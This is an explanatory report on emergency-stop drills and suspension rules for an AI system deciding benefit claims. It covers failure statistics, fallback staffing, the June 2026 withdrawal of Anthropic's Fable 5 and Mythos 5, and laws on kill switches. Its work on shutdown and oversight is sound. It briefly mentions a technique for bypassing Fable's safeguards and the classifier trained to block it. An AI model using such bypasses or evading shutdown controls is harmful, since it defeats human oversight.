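The formula treats drills as independent, like coin tosses, which is reasonable if the cause of a failure disappears by itself. For example, an engineer whose phone battery dies during the March drill will probably have a charged phone in June. But a release tool that ignores the freeze will keep ignoring it until somebody repairs it.

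Suppose the system fails 10% of its regular drills. Half of these failures are accidents, and half come from defects that cause every drill to fail until someone repairs them. If the engineers repair nothing, the system always fails the retest after a defect and fails it 10% of the time after an accident. Overall, it fails 55% of retests instead of 10%. The average number of drills before suspension falls from 110 to 20, or from 27.5 years to five.

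Two consecutive failures are much stronger evidence of a defect than one. After one failure, a defect and an accident are equally likely, but a second failure raises the chance of a defect to about 91%.

Repairs weaken that inference. If the engineers repair 80% of defects before the retest, the system fails only 19% of retests. Unrepaired defects cause just over half of those failures, and the rest happen by chance. The agency may still want to suspend the system, but it should not assume that the engineers ignored the problem.

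Engineers can also introduce a new fault while repairing an old one. Srivastava treats every change as a new claim that needs its own evidence, which is another reason to repeat the whole drill.

The probability of failure can also rise between drills. Shu and Wei describe how organisations cut staff and let their procedures for exceptions fall out of use once an automated system becomes part of their routine. If the one engineer at the agency who knows how to freeze the release tool left in April, four good results from the previous year would be a poor guide to what happens in June.

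### What a run of passes shows

After two years the agency's system has passed eight drills out of eight. This is encouraging, but a system with a fairly high failure rate could do the same by luck. If the true failure rate were 31%, the system would pass eight in a row about 5% of the time. Statisticians therefore call 31% the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. For *n* passes and no failures, the bound is:

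upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Consecutive passes | Upper bound on the failure rate | Time at four drills a year |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 31% | 2 years |
| 29 | 10% | About 7 years |
| 59 | 5% | Nearly 15 years |
| 299 | 1% | About 75 years |

Srivastava uses the same formula. In his invented example, a monitoring drill succeeds ten times out of ten, but the true success rate could still be as low as 69%. His ten passes allow for a failure rate of up to 31%, the same as the agency's eight, because he splits the 5% equally between a lower and an upper limit.

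Even a company with a large testing programme might not reach 59 drills. *Uber's Failover Architecture* (2026) describes drills in which Uber moves the work for all its cities to one region, sometimes at peak traffic. It reports about 43 drills in production and more than 70 in a test environment. If every production drill had passed, the upper bound on the failure rate would still be about 7%. These drills test whether a service can keep running, so here they indicate only how many live exercises a well-resourced company can carry out.

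The agency could run 59 simulations in a few days. They would provide good evidence about the technical steps if the team varied the timing and the injected faults. But all 59 would use the same copy, and if that copy lacks the analyst's reporting tool, none of the runs would test it. The simulations would also provide little evidence about whether the official answers her phone.

Old passes lose value as the system changes. By default, Srivastava's scheme invalidates evidence after a major change to a component the evidence critically depends on. It calls for a retest after a minor change and a review after a small patch. The scheme has no rule for many small patches that add up to a large change. A system that receives a major update every year would never accumulate 59 quarterly passes that all still counted.

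A change to the system can invalidate an earlier pass, but it should not erase a failure. A failure should count until the agency passes a drill. Otherwise the agency could fail in March, install a new version of the model in April and start again with a clean record.

### The case for a second chance

Suspension harms claimants because every hour of it adds more than 1,000 people to the queue. Suspending the system because an engineer's phone was off would be hard to defend. A retest helps the agency find out whether the failure was an accident before it suspends the system.

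A second chance also makes honest reporting easier. Eide and Holt warn that operators who expect any suspension to be permanent have an incentive to avoid detection instead of correcting faults. The agency's suspensions are temporary, but they still create a milder form of this incentive. A manager who knows that one late payment will close the service may be tempted to choose an easy scenario or look less closely at the payment log. If the first failure leads only to a repair, she has less reason to hide it. The pressure returns at the retest, so it is especially important that an outsider judge it.

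The main objection is that the agency keeps using a system it may be unable to stop. If the agency needs a real stop twice a year on average, there is about a 40% chance that it will need one in the three months between a failed drill and the next one. With the usual fault, a stop that takes 90 minutes could bring the number of wrong decisions to 320, well above the agency's tolerance of 200.

Carlucci and colleagues would not accept that risk for every kind of failure. If a system has become so entangled with others that it cannot be shut down safely, they require the organisation to restore its ability to do so before the system may continue any action that matters to safety. If the failure has already caused losses, the organisation must stop the system by other means, such as cutting its network access, and redesign the deployment before using it again. These restrictions apply after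 the first failure, but a retest seems reasonable when a shutdown works and finishes five minutes late.

Srivastava also makes the response depend on what else protects people. In his suggested defaults, if a safeguard that the organisation relies on fails a retest, the decision goes to a higher authority. If it was the only barrier against the harm, the organisation stops the system. "Retest" here includes routine checks, which he suggests holding monthly for the highest-risk cases, so a stop could follow the first failure. His worked example, an invented customer-service agent that issues refunds, is stricter, because a single failed drill invalidates the agent's authorisation. He describes the defaults as illustrative, and nobody has tested whether they lead to better decisions.

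At the benefits agency, the rule would differ between paths. If the payment system holds approvals for two hours, a wrong payment goes out only if both the stop and the hold fail. The council awards rent grants without such a delay, so only the stop can prevent a wrong award, and the agency would have to stop sharing scores with the council after a single failure.

The drill also needs to check that the two barriers do not fail together. A stop that fails 20% of the time and a hold that fails 10% of the time will both fail 2% of the time if they are independent, but up to 10% of the time if they depend on the same engineer or server. Srivastava recommends assuming that barriers may be linked until a test with both impaired shows otherwise.

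### Stricter versions of the rule

The agency can make the rule stricter without suspending the system after every failure. The simplest change is to count failures over more than two drills. Under a rule of two failures in any three consecutive drills, the agency would suspend a system that fails, passes and fails again, whereas under the rule of two consecutive failures the system could alternate in this way indefinitely.

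| Suspension after | Average drills if 10% fail | If 50% fail | If 90% fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| One failure | 10 | 2 | 1.1 |
| Two failures in any three drills | 63 | 4.7 | 2.2 |
| Two failures in a row | 110 | 6 | 2.3 |

Suspending after one failure would catch the middling system in about six months, but it would also suspend a system with a 10% failure rate every two and a half years on average. Suspending after two failures in three drills is a modest improvement on requiring two in a row. Its main advantage is that one easy retest no longer clears the record.

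A rule can also count failures over a period of time. *Simulating Arbitrage Optimization for Market Monitoring in Gas and Electricity Transmission Networks* (2026) describes such a rule in a US electricity market, where the operator checks whether a generator's unusually high offer has raised the price. If it has, the operator replaces the offer with a reference level. If the same owner fails this check again in the same area within 90 days, the operator restricts its offers for the following week.

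The benefits agency would need a longer period, preferably a year, because most quarters last 91 or 92 days, and a system could fail every quarterly drill without two failures falling within 90 days of each other. Unlike the two-failure rule, the electricity rule also has an immediate consequence for the first failure.

The agency could limit what the system may do until the retest. Halving the number of claims it decides would halve the harm, but Srivastava points out that a limit on volume does not block the route by which harm reaches people. His scheme requires a separate safeguard on that route, with evidence that it works. Since the agency's usual fault produces wrong refusals, a caseworker could approve each refusal before the letter goes out. Refusals make up 30% of decisions, so caseworkers would have 360 to review each hour, more than twice what they can handle, and many caseworkers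 would probably follow the model's recommendation anyway. The agency could hold the excess refusals until the retest, but this would only be practical for a few days.

A short deadline for the retest reduces the risk more. If the agency retests within 14 days instead of three months, the chance of needing a real stop in the meantime falls from about 40% to about 7%. The engineers may not finish a difficult repair in that time. If the agency has not retested by the deadline, it should count this as a second failure, because it still has no evidence that it can stop the system.

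Some failures are too serious for the agency to wait even 14 days. It could suspend the system immediately if the engineers cannot stop it at all, or if stopping it takes more than two hours, by which time a real fault could have caused 380 wrong decisions. The agency should set this threshold before the drill, for the same reason it sets the ordinary limit beforehand.

A system that decides benefit claims should probably be suspended after two failures in any three drills, or immediately after a gross miss, with a 14-day deadline for the retest. An institution whose system only sorts incoming post could reasonably keep the simpler rule of two consecutive failures. An institution that cannot reverse its system's decisions and has no other safeguard against wrong ones should suspend the system after a single failure.

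## Suspension, fallback and return to service

In the June retest, the payment system sent an approval 41 minutes after the official's order, 11 minutes too late. Because the agency failed to stop the system in time, the rule now requires it to suspend the system. The agency may still be able to do this, because a suspension can be slower than the emergency stop that the drill tested. If the model is working normally, the agency can withdraw it over two or three days and check each step before starting the next.

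### A planned withdrawal

If the retest was a live stop of the whole service, the model is already off when the observer announces the result that evening, and the engineers can leave it off. If the retest covered one region, the model is still deciding claims everywhere else, and the engineers can withdraw it region by region. They stop sending it a region's new claims, let it finish the ones it has started, and hold the resulting payments until someone compares them with the ledger. The council's cached scores expire within 20 minutes. A stray approval at minute 41 fails a drill, but staff have all afternoon to find it during a planned withdrawal.

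Eide and Holt set out a similar sequence for robots. The robot first enters a restricted mode and slows down. It then brings its current task to a safe intermediate point, such as returning a patient to a supported position, and asks a qualified person to take over. If nobody does so within a set time, the robot makes a controlled stop. The robot's authorisation has to specify who is qualified, how long the robot should wait, and what happens if no qualified person is available. The benefits agency also needs a plan for when no qualified person is available. It should decide before Thursday whether a region whose caseworkers are not ready that morning will lose the service or keep the model for another day.

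If a fault appears during the withdrawal, the official still orders an emergency stop, because a stop that takes 41 minutes is much better than no stop at all.

### The order, notice and exceptions

The official who can order an emergency stop also signs the suspension. After a second failure she must withdraw the system, because the rule would be only a recommendation if she had a choice. She does decide how to withdraw it.

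Her order covers every place on the drill's list and every stored version of the model. It also covers uses that staff may consider too minor to mention, such as the fraud team's risk scores. A narrower suspension is possible only if the gateway can identify the claims it applies to. For example, the agency cannot suspend the model for self-employed claimants alone if nothing in the application shows who is self-employed.

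Perez proposes that when a public authority orders the interruption of an AI system in an emergency, it should give reasons, set the conditions for resumption and name who may certify that they are met. The order would also expire after a short period unless the authority showed again that it was necessary. These requirements suit the agency's suspension, except for expiry. Expiry protects a company from a regulator that has lost interest in the case, but at the agency it would return the system to service even if nobody had shown that they could stop it. The suspension should therefore last until the system meets the conditions, and any exception to the suspension should expire.

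A planned withdrawal also leaves time to notify people. The caseworkers' managers need to hear first, because they have to cancel other work. The council needs at least a day to prepare to award rent grants without the scores. Claimants need a realistic waiting time on the application page and a way to report an emergency.

The official is responsible for the queue, so she should not be the one to grant exceptions. The agency's board could grant an exception for seven days and renew it once, after hearing from someone outside the engineering team. The board should name the claims the model may still decide and the safeguard that will protect those claimants during the exception.

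### Minimum service and the queue

The agency can assign 60 caseworkers during the suspension, and each decides four claims an hour, for a total of 240. Claims still arrive at 1,200 an hour, so 960 people join the queue every hour, and 7,680 are left waiting after an eight-hour day. The agency would need 300 caseworkers to keep up by hand.

It therefore has to define a minimum service. Perez proposes a legal duty on hospitals, banks and utilities to sustain essential services during an AI-related interruption. They would have to provide enough service to triage patients, authorise payments or maintain water supplies, but would not have to restore the normal level. Rules for each sector would set that minimum. Perez finds no such duty in existing continuity law or AI legislation.

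The agency's drills use a minimum of 150 urgent claims an hour, which takes 38 caseworkers. If a suspension lasts for weeks, the agency also needs to make a promise to claimants. For example, it could promise a decision by the end of the next working day to anyone who will run out of money for food or lose their home within a week.

Triage, or ranking claims by urgency, makes it possible to keep that promise if no more than 20% of claims are urgent. At 15%, there are 180 urgent claims an hour, and the caseworkers can decide all of them and 60 others. At 25%, there are 300, and 60 people with urgent claims have to wait each hour.

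Sorting also takes time. If caseworkers spend a minute reading each claim to judge its urgency, 20 of the 60 will be busy sorting, and the other 40 will decide only 160 claims an hour. It is quicker to ask claimants on the form when their money will run out and whether they have an eviction date. Some will exaggerate, so caseworkers should check a sample. They should not use the model's scores to sort the queue, because the suspended system would then still affect who gets paid first.

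Triage does not reduce the total number of claims to be decided. With 180 urgent claims an hour, caseworkers reach only one in 17 of the non-urgent ones, and the claim of someone who could manage for three weeks will become urgent in the fourth. The agency therefore has to re-sort the queue regularly and find another way to decide the straightforward claims.

A simple rule can shorten the queue. Suppose 40% of claims are renewals in which the claimant reports no change and the tax and housing records agree. Ordinary software with no learned model can keep paying these claimants the same amount, which removes 480 claims an hour from the queue.

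| Arrangement | Claims decided an hour | Claims left waiting an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 60 caseworkers | 240 | 960 |
| 60 caseworkers who first sort every claim by hand | 160 | 1,040 |
| 60 caseworkers and the renewal rule | 720 | 480 |
| The same, with 40 borrowed staff who decide two claims an hour | 800 | 400 |
| 300 caseworkers | 1,200 | None |

The rule should approve claims or send them to a caseworker, but never reject them. It cannot assess irregular earnings or choose between two records that disagree. If the model set last year's payment too low, renewing that payment also repeats the mistake. The agency could make provisional payments to people still waiting and adjust the amounts after the decision. This would cost money in overpayments but prevent some of the worst effects of the delay.

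### Staff, skills and records

Shelby sorts a firm's uses of AI by how important the service is and how easily the firm could manage without the AI. A use is substitutable if the firm could switch to another model with acceptable effort and delay. It is degradable if the firm could fall back on a manual process or a set of rules within its tolerance for disruption, and irreducible if the service would fail when the AI did.

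| Tier | Importance | Without the AI | Recommended treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | Irreducible | Seek assurance from the provider, plan an exit, inform the board and try to create a fallback |
| 2 | High | Degradable or substitutable | Set a tolerance for running without the AI and rehearse the change |
| 3 | Low | Irreducible | Contain the use and watch for it spreading into important services |
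| 4 | Low | Substitutable | Apply ordinary monitoring and change control |

The benefits system belongs in Tier 2 as long as the caseworkers can decide the urgent claims. One of Shelby's examples is a customer-service chatbot whose firm still has a staffed contact centre. If the firm cuts the centre below what the fallback requires, the chatbot moves towards Tier 1 without anyone deciding it should. The same would happen at the agency if it moved 20 of its 60 caseworkers to other posts, because the remaining 40 could decide only 160 claims an hour, fewer than the 180 urgent ones. Shelby's tiers are qualitative, and two assessors might well disagree about an "acceptable" effort, but a drill that measures how many claims the caseworkers decide can settle part of the disagreement.

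Those caseworkers also have to remember how to decide a claim. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, present a mathematical model of how people lose skills that they hand over to AI. It assumes that learning requires some existing skill, that it requires practice, and that people forget what they don't use. The change in a person's skill over time is:

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

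H is skill, from 0 to 1, and D is the share of the work that the person delegates to AI. α and β are the speeds of learning and forgetting, and ε is a small term that allows relearning from almost no skill. If a caseworker delegates everything, D is 1, so the learning term disappears and only forgetting remains. In a second equation, people delegate more as the AI outperforms them and as their colleagues delegate.

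Park and colleagues fitted the forgetting rate to published results from four fields. In one, endoscopists detected 21% fewer growths without AI after 12 weeks of working with it. At that rate, a caseworker who delegated everything would lose about 65% of her skill in a year, compared with about 2% at the rate fitted to airline pilots. An agency would have to test its own staff to learn where they fall in that range.

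In simulations of 100 people, average skill stayed above 0.80 as long as the AI's capability was below 0.80 on the same scale. Skill dropped most steeply when the AI's capability was around 0.85, and at 0.90 only 0.16 of full skill remained. Park and colleagues call this threshold a hypothesis derived from the model, and nobody has yet observed the sudden collapse. Evidence supports the model's forgetting rates, although each rate comes from a single measured decline.

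In a simulation of compulsory practice with the AI's capability set at 0.90, doing 20% of tasks without AI raised skill from 0.16 to only 0.31, a 92% increase. Keeping skill above half required doing 40% of tasks without AI.

Even as a rough guide, this suggests that drills provide too little practice. Four drill days a year make up less than 2% of working days, while the smallest amount of practice in the simulation was 10%. If each caseworker spent one day a week deciding claims without the model, 12 would be practising on any given day, and they would decide 384 claims, or 4% of the day's total. That seems a reasonable share to set aside to keep the fallback usable, and the practice would also show managers which parts of the written procedure are out of date.

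The caseworkers need records as well as skills. Perez recommends that institutions keep offline copies of essential records where an AI agent cannot change them, and test restoring them. At the agency, these would include the previous night's case files and the current payment rates. During the suspension, caseworkers should record their decisions in a form the payment system can read, so nobody has to retype thousands of them later.

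### Whether suspension does more harm

Based on the figures so far, a manager could fairly object that the suspension will hurt far more people than the late payment did. With the usual fault, a stop that takes 41 minutes instead of 30 lets through 22 extra wrong decisions. The agency has about a 7% chance of needing a real stop in any two weeks, so keeping the system running for that long would lead to fewer than two extra wrong decisions on average. Suspending it for the same ten working days would leave 76,800 people waiting, or 38,400 with the renewal rule.

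The weak point in this argument is the 41-minute figure, which was the delay on one path on one day. The engineers had already repaired the March fault when the June one appeared, and nobody knows how long a third fault would take to clear. The calculation also assumes the usual fault. A fault that made half of the decisions wrong would produce 110 extra errors in the same 11 minutes.

Accepting the objection every time would also reward agencies for keeping fewer caseworkers, because having fewer would strengthen their case for never suspending the system.

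But the board can avoid much of the harm by granting an exception. Suppose it limits the model to 1,000 claims an hour. The usual fault then produces 100 wrong decisions an hour, and the agency reaches its tolerance of 200 after 120 minutes. Detection, notification and assessment take 70 minutes, which leaves 50 for the stop, so a 41-minute stop is now fast enough. The 60 caseworkers can decide the other 200 claims an hour, and nobody has to wait. After the 62-minute stop in March, the board would have had to set the limit at about 900 claims an hour, and 60 people an hour would have joined the queue.

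Limiting the system's volume is better for claimants than a full suspension if the engineers have found the cause of the delay and can show that the delay has an upper limit. This exception to suspension still expires after seven days, and the system has to pass its next drill at the full 1,200 claims an hour. If the engineers cannot say how long the next stop might take, no limit on volume will make the system safe to keep running, and the agency should suspend it and accept the queue.

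### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US company Anthropic had very little time to plan when it withdrew two AI models in June 2026. It had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on Tuesday 9 June. Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, went to a small group of partners working on cybersecurity.

Accounts of the following Friday differ. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. An official said the administration had already spent hours that day trying to persuade the company to pull the latest model. Fortune (2026) also reports a 90-minute deadline, which a source familiar with Anthropic said came without warning.

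Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives 5:21 p.m. as the time the written order arrived. Users lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m., according to Axios. The withdrawal took nine hours from the telephone call but less than five from the written order. An institution that accepts orders by telephone should decide beforehand whether its time limit runs from the call or the written order.

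The order barred foreign nationals from both models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government was concerned about a technique for bypassing Fable's safeguards. Anthropic argued that other public models could find the same software flaws, so the concern did not justify a recall.

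Customers could fall back on Anthropic's other models, but this worked better for people than for software. According to am.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026), new sessions moved to the user's default model or to the older Opus 4.8. Fable sessions already in progress ended with an error, and requests for Fable through the developer platform failed.

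Forrester's *Total Recall* says the disruption to businesses was probably small, because the models were only three days old and few companies had built them into products. A year later, the same order could have stopped many services at once. Forrester advises companies to test a fallback model before they need it and to list every workflow that depends on one named model. Even a tested replacement may behave differently, so an agency that switched its claims to another model would have to approve a new decision system.

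Anthropic restored access in stages. The government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day on Anthropic's own services, with other companies' cloud platforms to follow. Bove (2026) calls the outcome a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

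Before the models returned to service, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The company says that the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless requests. Government researchers tested it. The classifier addressed the reason for the withdrawal, but none of the measures Anthropic announced was a way to check nationality, so a similar order would probably have forced the company to withdraw the models from everyone again.

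### Return to service

At the benefits agency, the difficulty of stopping is the reason for the suspension, so the conditions for return have to address it directly. Eide and Holt propose a recovery process with up to four stages, the last only after a revocation:

| Stage | Eide and Holt's requirement | At the benefits agency |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow operation | People confirm every consequential output before it takes effect | Caseworkers decide claims while the model assesses the same ones |
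| Supervised trial | The system works under full human oversight, for a set time and on set tasks | The model decides a tenth of the claims |
| Audited restoration | An audit covers the record, the root cause and the repair | Someone outside the engineering team confirms the cause and the repair |
| Revalidation | A revoked system repeats its full certification | A system that needed a new model or a new payment connection goes through the original approval again |

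Eide and Holt wrote this untested process for robots that had drifted from their certified behaviour. In their version of shadow operation, an output takes effect once a person confirms it. Many caseworkers would confirm the model's answers because of automation bias, so it is safer for the agency to hide those answers until the caseworkers have decided. At 240 comparisons an hour, the agency would have 1,920 by the end of the first day. These would show whether the model was still accurate after months of repairs, but not whether its payments stop on time.

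*Exercised, Rarely Recovered* gives some reason not to restart the system from the state the engineers saved when they withdrew it. In its 128 reports of recovery mechanisms in use with AI agents, the ones that restore an earlier state have the poorest record. Rolling back led to a full recovery in one of 15 reports, and some users who resumed from a checkpoint found that their settings had disappeared. Logs did best, with seven full recoveries in 25 reports and no outright failures, because operators could use them to find and repair the problem. Again, these are not failure rates, and AI models did the initial coding, although the author checked every label. Even so, the agency would be wise to start with an empty queue and the approved settings, and to reload the waiting claims from its own records.

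The agency should hold a stop drill before the system returns, although Eide and Holt do not ask for one. An audit can confirm that the engineers repaired the payment system, but only a drill can show that the whole stop now finishes within 30 minutes. The supervised trial is a good time to hold the drill. At 120 claims an hour, the usual fault causes 12 wrong decisions an hour, so the agency would have more than 15 hours to complete a stop before reaching its tolerance. If the stop takes 41 minutes again, the drill still fails, but few claimants are at risk.

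A small trial can also make the result look too good, because the payment system clears a short list of approvals faster than a long one. The team should add fictitious claims to raise the load to 1,200 an hour.

A single pass is weak evidence, since a system that fails half its drills has an even chance of passing the next one. Requiring two passes reduces its chance of success to one in four. The first drill could be a simulation that recreates the March and June faults, and the second a live drill during the trial. Eide and Holt similarly require a system seeking recertification to be retested on its confirmed failures. A third drill would provide more evidence but prolong the suspension, and every extra day adds thousands of people to the queue.

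The official who authorises the return will be under pressure to clear that queue quickly. The system can process 1,500 claims an hour, but at that speed the time limit for a stop falls from 30 minutes to 10, and a system that has just passed its drills in 22 minutes would no longer meet it. The agency should therefore hold the system at 1,200 claims an hour, which is enough to keep up with new claims, and leave the caseworkers on the old ones. If 38,400 claims are waiting, 60 caseworkers will need another 20 working days to clear them.

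## What laws require and what incidents show

Most of the benefits agency's procedure goes beyond its legal duties. Laws and official guidance often require that people can stop an AI system, but they rarely set a time limit for stopping it, and hardly any require an institution to practise doing so. The duty may also fall on the company that built the model instead of the agency that decides claims with it.

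### Duties on institutions that use AI

The best-known legal duty to make AI systems stoppable is in the EU's AI Act. Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that developed it, to design the system so that a person can use a stop button or similar procedure to halt it in a "safe state". High-risk systems include those that assess benefit claims, credit applications and job candidates.

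The duty was due to apply to such systems from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July, postponed it to 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI built into regulated products, such as machinery, the date is now 2 August 2028.

An agency that only uses the system is a deployer, and its main duty to stop using it is in Article 26. If the agency has reason to consider that the system may present a risk even when staff follow the provider's instructions, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the national authority. Perez calls this condition a self-judging trigger because the agency decides whether it has such a reason. An agency with a long queue and few caseworkers has an obvious motive to decide that it has no such reason.

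The Act sets no time limit for stopping the system. It requires serious incidents to be reported within 15 days, or within ten if someone has died. The limit is two days in the most urgent categories, and the benefits system makes 57,600 decisions in that time. The Act also does not define a safe state, so it is unclear whether a model that has been switched off is in one if the payment system still holds the model's approvals.

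An agency can also become the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, modifies it substantially or changes its intended purpose. The original company then owes the agency information and technical access, but Perez points out that under the Act this help is mainly for showing that the system complies with the rules. The legal duty can therefore pass to an agency that is less able to stop the system than the company that still runs the model.

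Since January 2025, the Digital Operational Resilience Act has separately required banks and insurers in the EU to run tests. All but the smallest firms must test their continuity and recovery plans for computer systems at least once a year. They must also set recovery time objectives, correct the weaknesses that tests reveal, and activate containment plans without delay when an incident occurs.

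This is much closer to a drill than anything in the AI Act, but its time objectives are for restoring services. A credit model that runs normally but scores applicants badly might not count as an incident if the computers and data are sound. A bank could fill this gap by adding a revocation to its yearly exercise, since many of the people it needs will already be there.

India's central bank, the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), published draft guidance on models in June 2026 and the final version on 3 December. The draft, RBI's *Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management, 2026* (2026), made banks and other lenders accountable for every model they used, including those bought from suppliers. It called for "override, suspension, or deactivation mechanisms, including kill-switch arrangements", as quoted by ThePrint.

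Other parts of the draft would have helped a lender prepare for a revocation drill. The lender's continuity plan was to cover a model that performed badly or was unavailable, with a fallback such as manual work or a substitute. Its inventory was to record which models supplied each model and which ones used its results. A material change to a model was to restart validation and approval. DSCI's *Brief on RBI's Draft Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management* (2026), by an Indian industry body for data security, describes the kill switch as allowing "immediate deactivation" and lists how deactivation would work in practice among the points that seemed to invite comment.

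The final version gives lenders more freedom. According to Mint's *RBI makes bank boards accountable for AI model risks, allows more flexibility*, it sets no implementation date and no uniform standard for kill switches, although respondents had suggested one. Each lender's board approves its own policy. The definition of a model now excludes fixed, rule-based systems, so it would normally exclude a lender's rules-based fallback. The RBI still expects suitable controls if that fallback is important to the business. Kumari (2026) reports in *RBI eases third-party model validation norms, sets additional AI safeguards* that AI that generates content or acts on other systems by itself faces additional requirements, including human oversight.

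The main US guidance is voluntary. Manage 2.4 in NIST's 2023 AI Risk Management Framework recommends having mechanisms to supersede, disengage or deactivate a system whose performance or outcomes are inconsistent with its intended use, and assigning responsibility for them. This covers wrong decisions as well as breakdowns, so it fits the benefits agency's fault, but it sets no time limit.

Australia's government standard requires an agency that permanently shuts down a system to keep its compliance records, disable the computing resources dedicated to it, and securely decommission or repurpose the equipment, which includes wiping servers and storage. These steps are sensible at the end of a system's life, but wiping the servers during an emergency stop could destroy evidence that investigators need and would make it much harder to return the system to service.

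Korea and Vietnam have binding laws that apply to AI systems already in operation. In Korea, the head of any central government agency can ask those who develop, use or provide AI to activate an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life or body. They must comply unless they have good cause to refuse. A wrongly refused rent payment might not count as imminent harm of that kind. In Vietnam, developers and providers must promptly repair, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident, while deployers must record the incident, report it and help with the response. The authorities can also require a suspension.

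| Instrument and status | Must a stop be possible? | Time limit for the stop? | Must the stop be tested? | Consequence of a failed test? | Conditions for return? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: binding, but postponed for high-risk systems | Yes | No | No drill required | No | No |
| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act: binding on financial firms | Containment plans, but no specific duty for AI | For recovery only | Continuity and recovery plans, yearly | Firm must correct the weakness | Not for AI specifically |
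| Korea's informatization law: binding | Ministry may recommend it; users must normally obey a shutdown request | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Vietnam's AI law: binding | Implied by the duty to suspend | "Promptly" | Not stated | Not stated | Authority may require reassessment |
| RBI draft, June 2026: replaced | Yes, including a kill switch | "Immediate", in DSCI's summary | Validation of the model | Action if the model's risk is too high | New validation after a material change |
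| RBI final guidance, December 2026: not binding in detail | No uniform standard for kill switches | Left to the lender | Left to the lender | Left to the lender | Left to the lender |
| NIST Manage 2.4: voluntary | Recommended | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Australian standard: for government agencies | Covers permanent shutdown | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not applicable |

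None of these instruments gives a limit in minutes or hours for stopping an AI system, or requires an institution to suspend a system that cannot be stopped in time.

### Duties on frontier developers

Political debate about "kill switches" mostly concerns frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. A law for these companies might not apply to the benefits agency, even if the agency's system runs on one of their models.

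In the US, Representative Ted Lieu introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House on 23 July 2026, with one cosponsor. It would require developers above certain levels of computing power and revenue to be able to stop a model from producing outputs, cut off access, suspend a particular pattern of use, and shut the system down. After a defined type of incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to take such measures. A company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but it would have to obey the order in the meantime.

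The bill went to the House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection, and Congress had not enacted it by early October. As Perez notes, the bill does not state when a system may resume. Under it, the Secretary would consider requiring companies to move work to a backup system or an earlier version of the technology. Knight Capital's rollback is a reason to test the earlier version first.

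California's legislature passed a similar bill, S.B. 1047, in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. The bill would have required developers to be able to "promptly" enact a full shutdown of a model, its training and any derivatives they controlled. They would also have had to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure.

California's later frontier AI law, SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, instead require developers to report critical safety incidents. California generally allows 15 days and New York 72 hours, but both allow only 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Neither law gives the office that receives the report the power to stop the model.

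The federal government has no dedicated power of this kind either. In June it used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models, and the company responded by withdrawing both from everyone. Executive Order 14409, also issued in June, sets up voluntary government access to some models before release. The White House accord that six companies signed in September covers internal controls and audits, but not how to halt a system.

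EU law goes further by letting the European Commission require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. If the company refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This power covers the model's availability on the market, and using it would not remove the benefits model's approvals from the payment system.

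The companies' own safety frameworks also concentrate on earlier stages. Perez finds that those of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI provide for delaying or withholding a model, but not for halting one that is already running. Microsoft's more general Responsible AI Standard, from 2022, requires developers to describe how they would roll a system back or turn features off, and how long each measure takes to reach every endpoint. An institution could usefully borrow this provision, which comes close to requiring a stop time, although a developer could satisfy it with an estimate.

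### How many instruments require a stop

Perez surveyed 40 instruments whose main purpose is to govern AI, including laws, international agreements, technical standards and company frameworks. Only seven contain a binding requirement to stop something: the EU AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two Chinese measures, two Korean acts and Vietnam's AI law.

Of the seven, only the EU AI Act, the older of the Korean acts and the Vietnamese law apply to the AI system while it is operating. The others mostly restrict a service or its use. In California, for instance, a provider must revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of learning that the customer has altered a content generator so that it can no longer label its output. This sets a deadline for withdrawing authority, but the system keeps running for every other customer.

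The survey excludes vehicle codes, employment discrimination law and other rules for activities that existed before AI, though such laws could also stop an AI system. A bank or employer may therefore have duties that are not included in the count of seven.

Perez lists six places where somebody might halt an AI agent: the model, its connections to tools, the server running the agent's program, the servers running the model, the processors beneath them, and the power supply. Different companies may control these places. The 40 instruments leave a gap that matters for drills, because none provides for a coordinated halt at several of these places and none covers the servers, processors or power supply.

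The benefits agency had to devise its own isolation sequence for the same reason. Perez proposes that, before a system goes into use, a plan should bind every party whose help would be needed to stop it. A drill would be a good way to test such a plan, though the proposal does not require one.

### Stops in older industries

Aviation has a much more complete procedure for returning a system to service. After two fatal crashes involving flight-control software, China grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on 11 March 2019, the EU's regulator did so on 12 March, and the US Federal Aviation Administration on 13 March. All three acted on preliminary evidence, before investigators had established the cause.

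The US order gave no end date. The regulator lifted it in November 2020, after setting out the corrective action each aircraft needed before flying again. The return also involved software changes and new pilot training. This case supports the agency's choice to keep a suspended system off until it meets stated conditions, even if that takes longer than expected.

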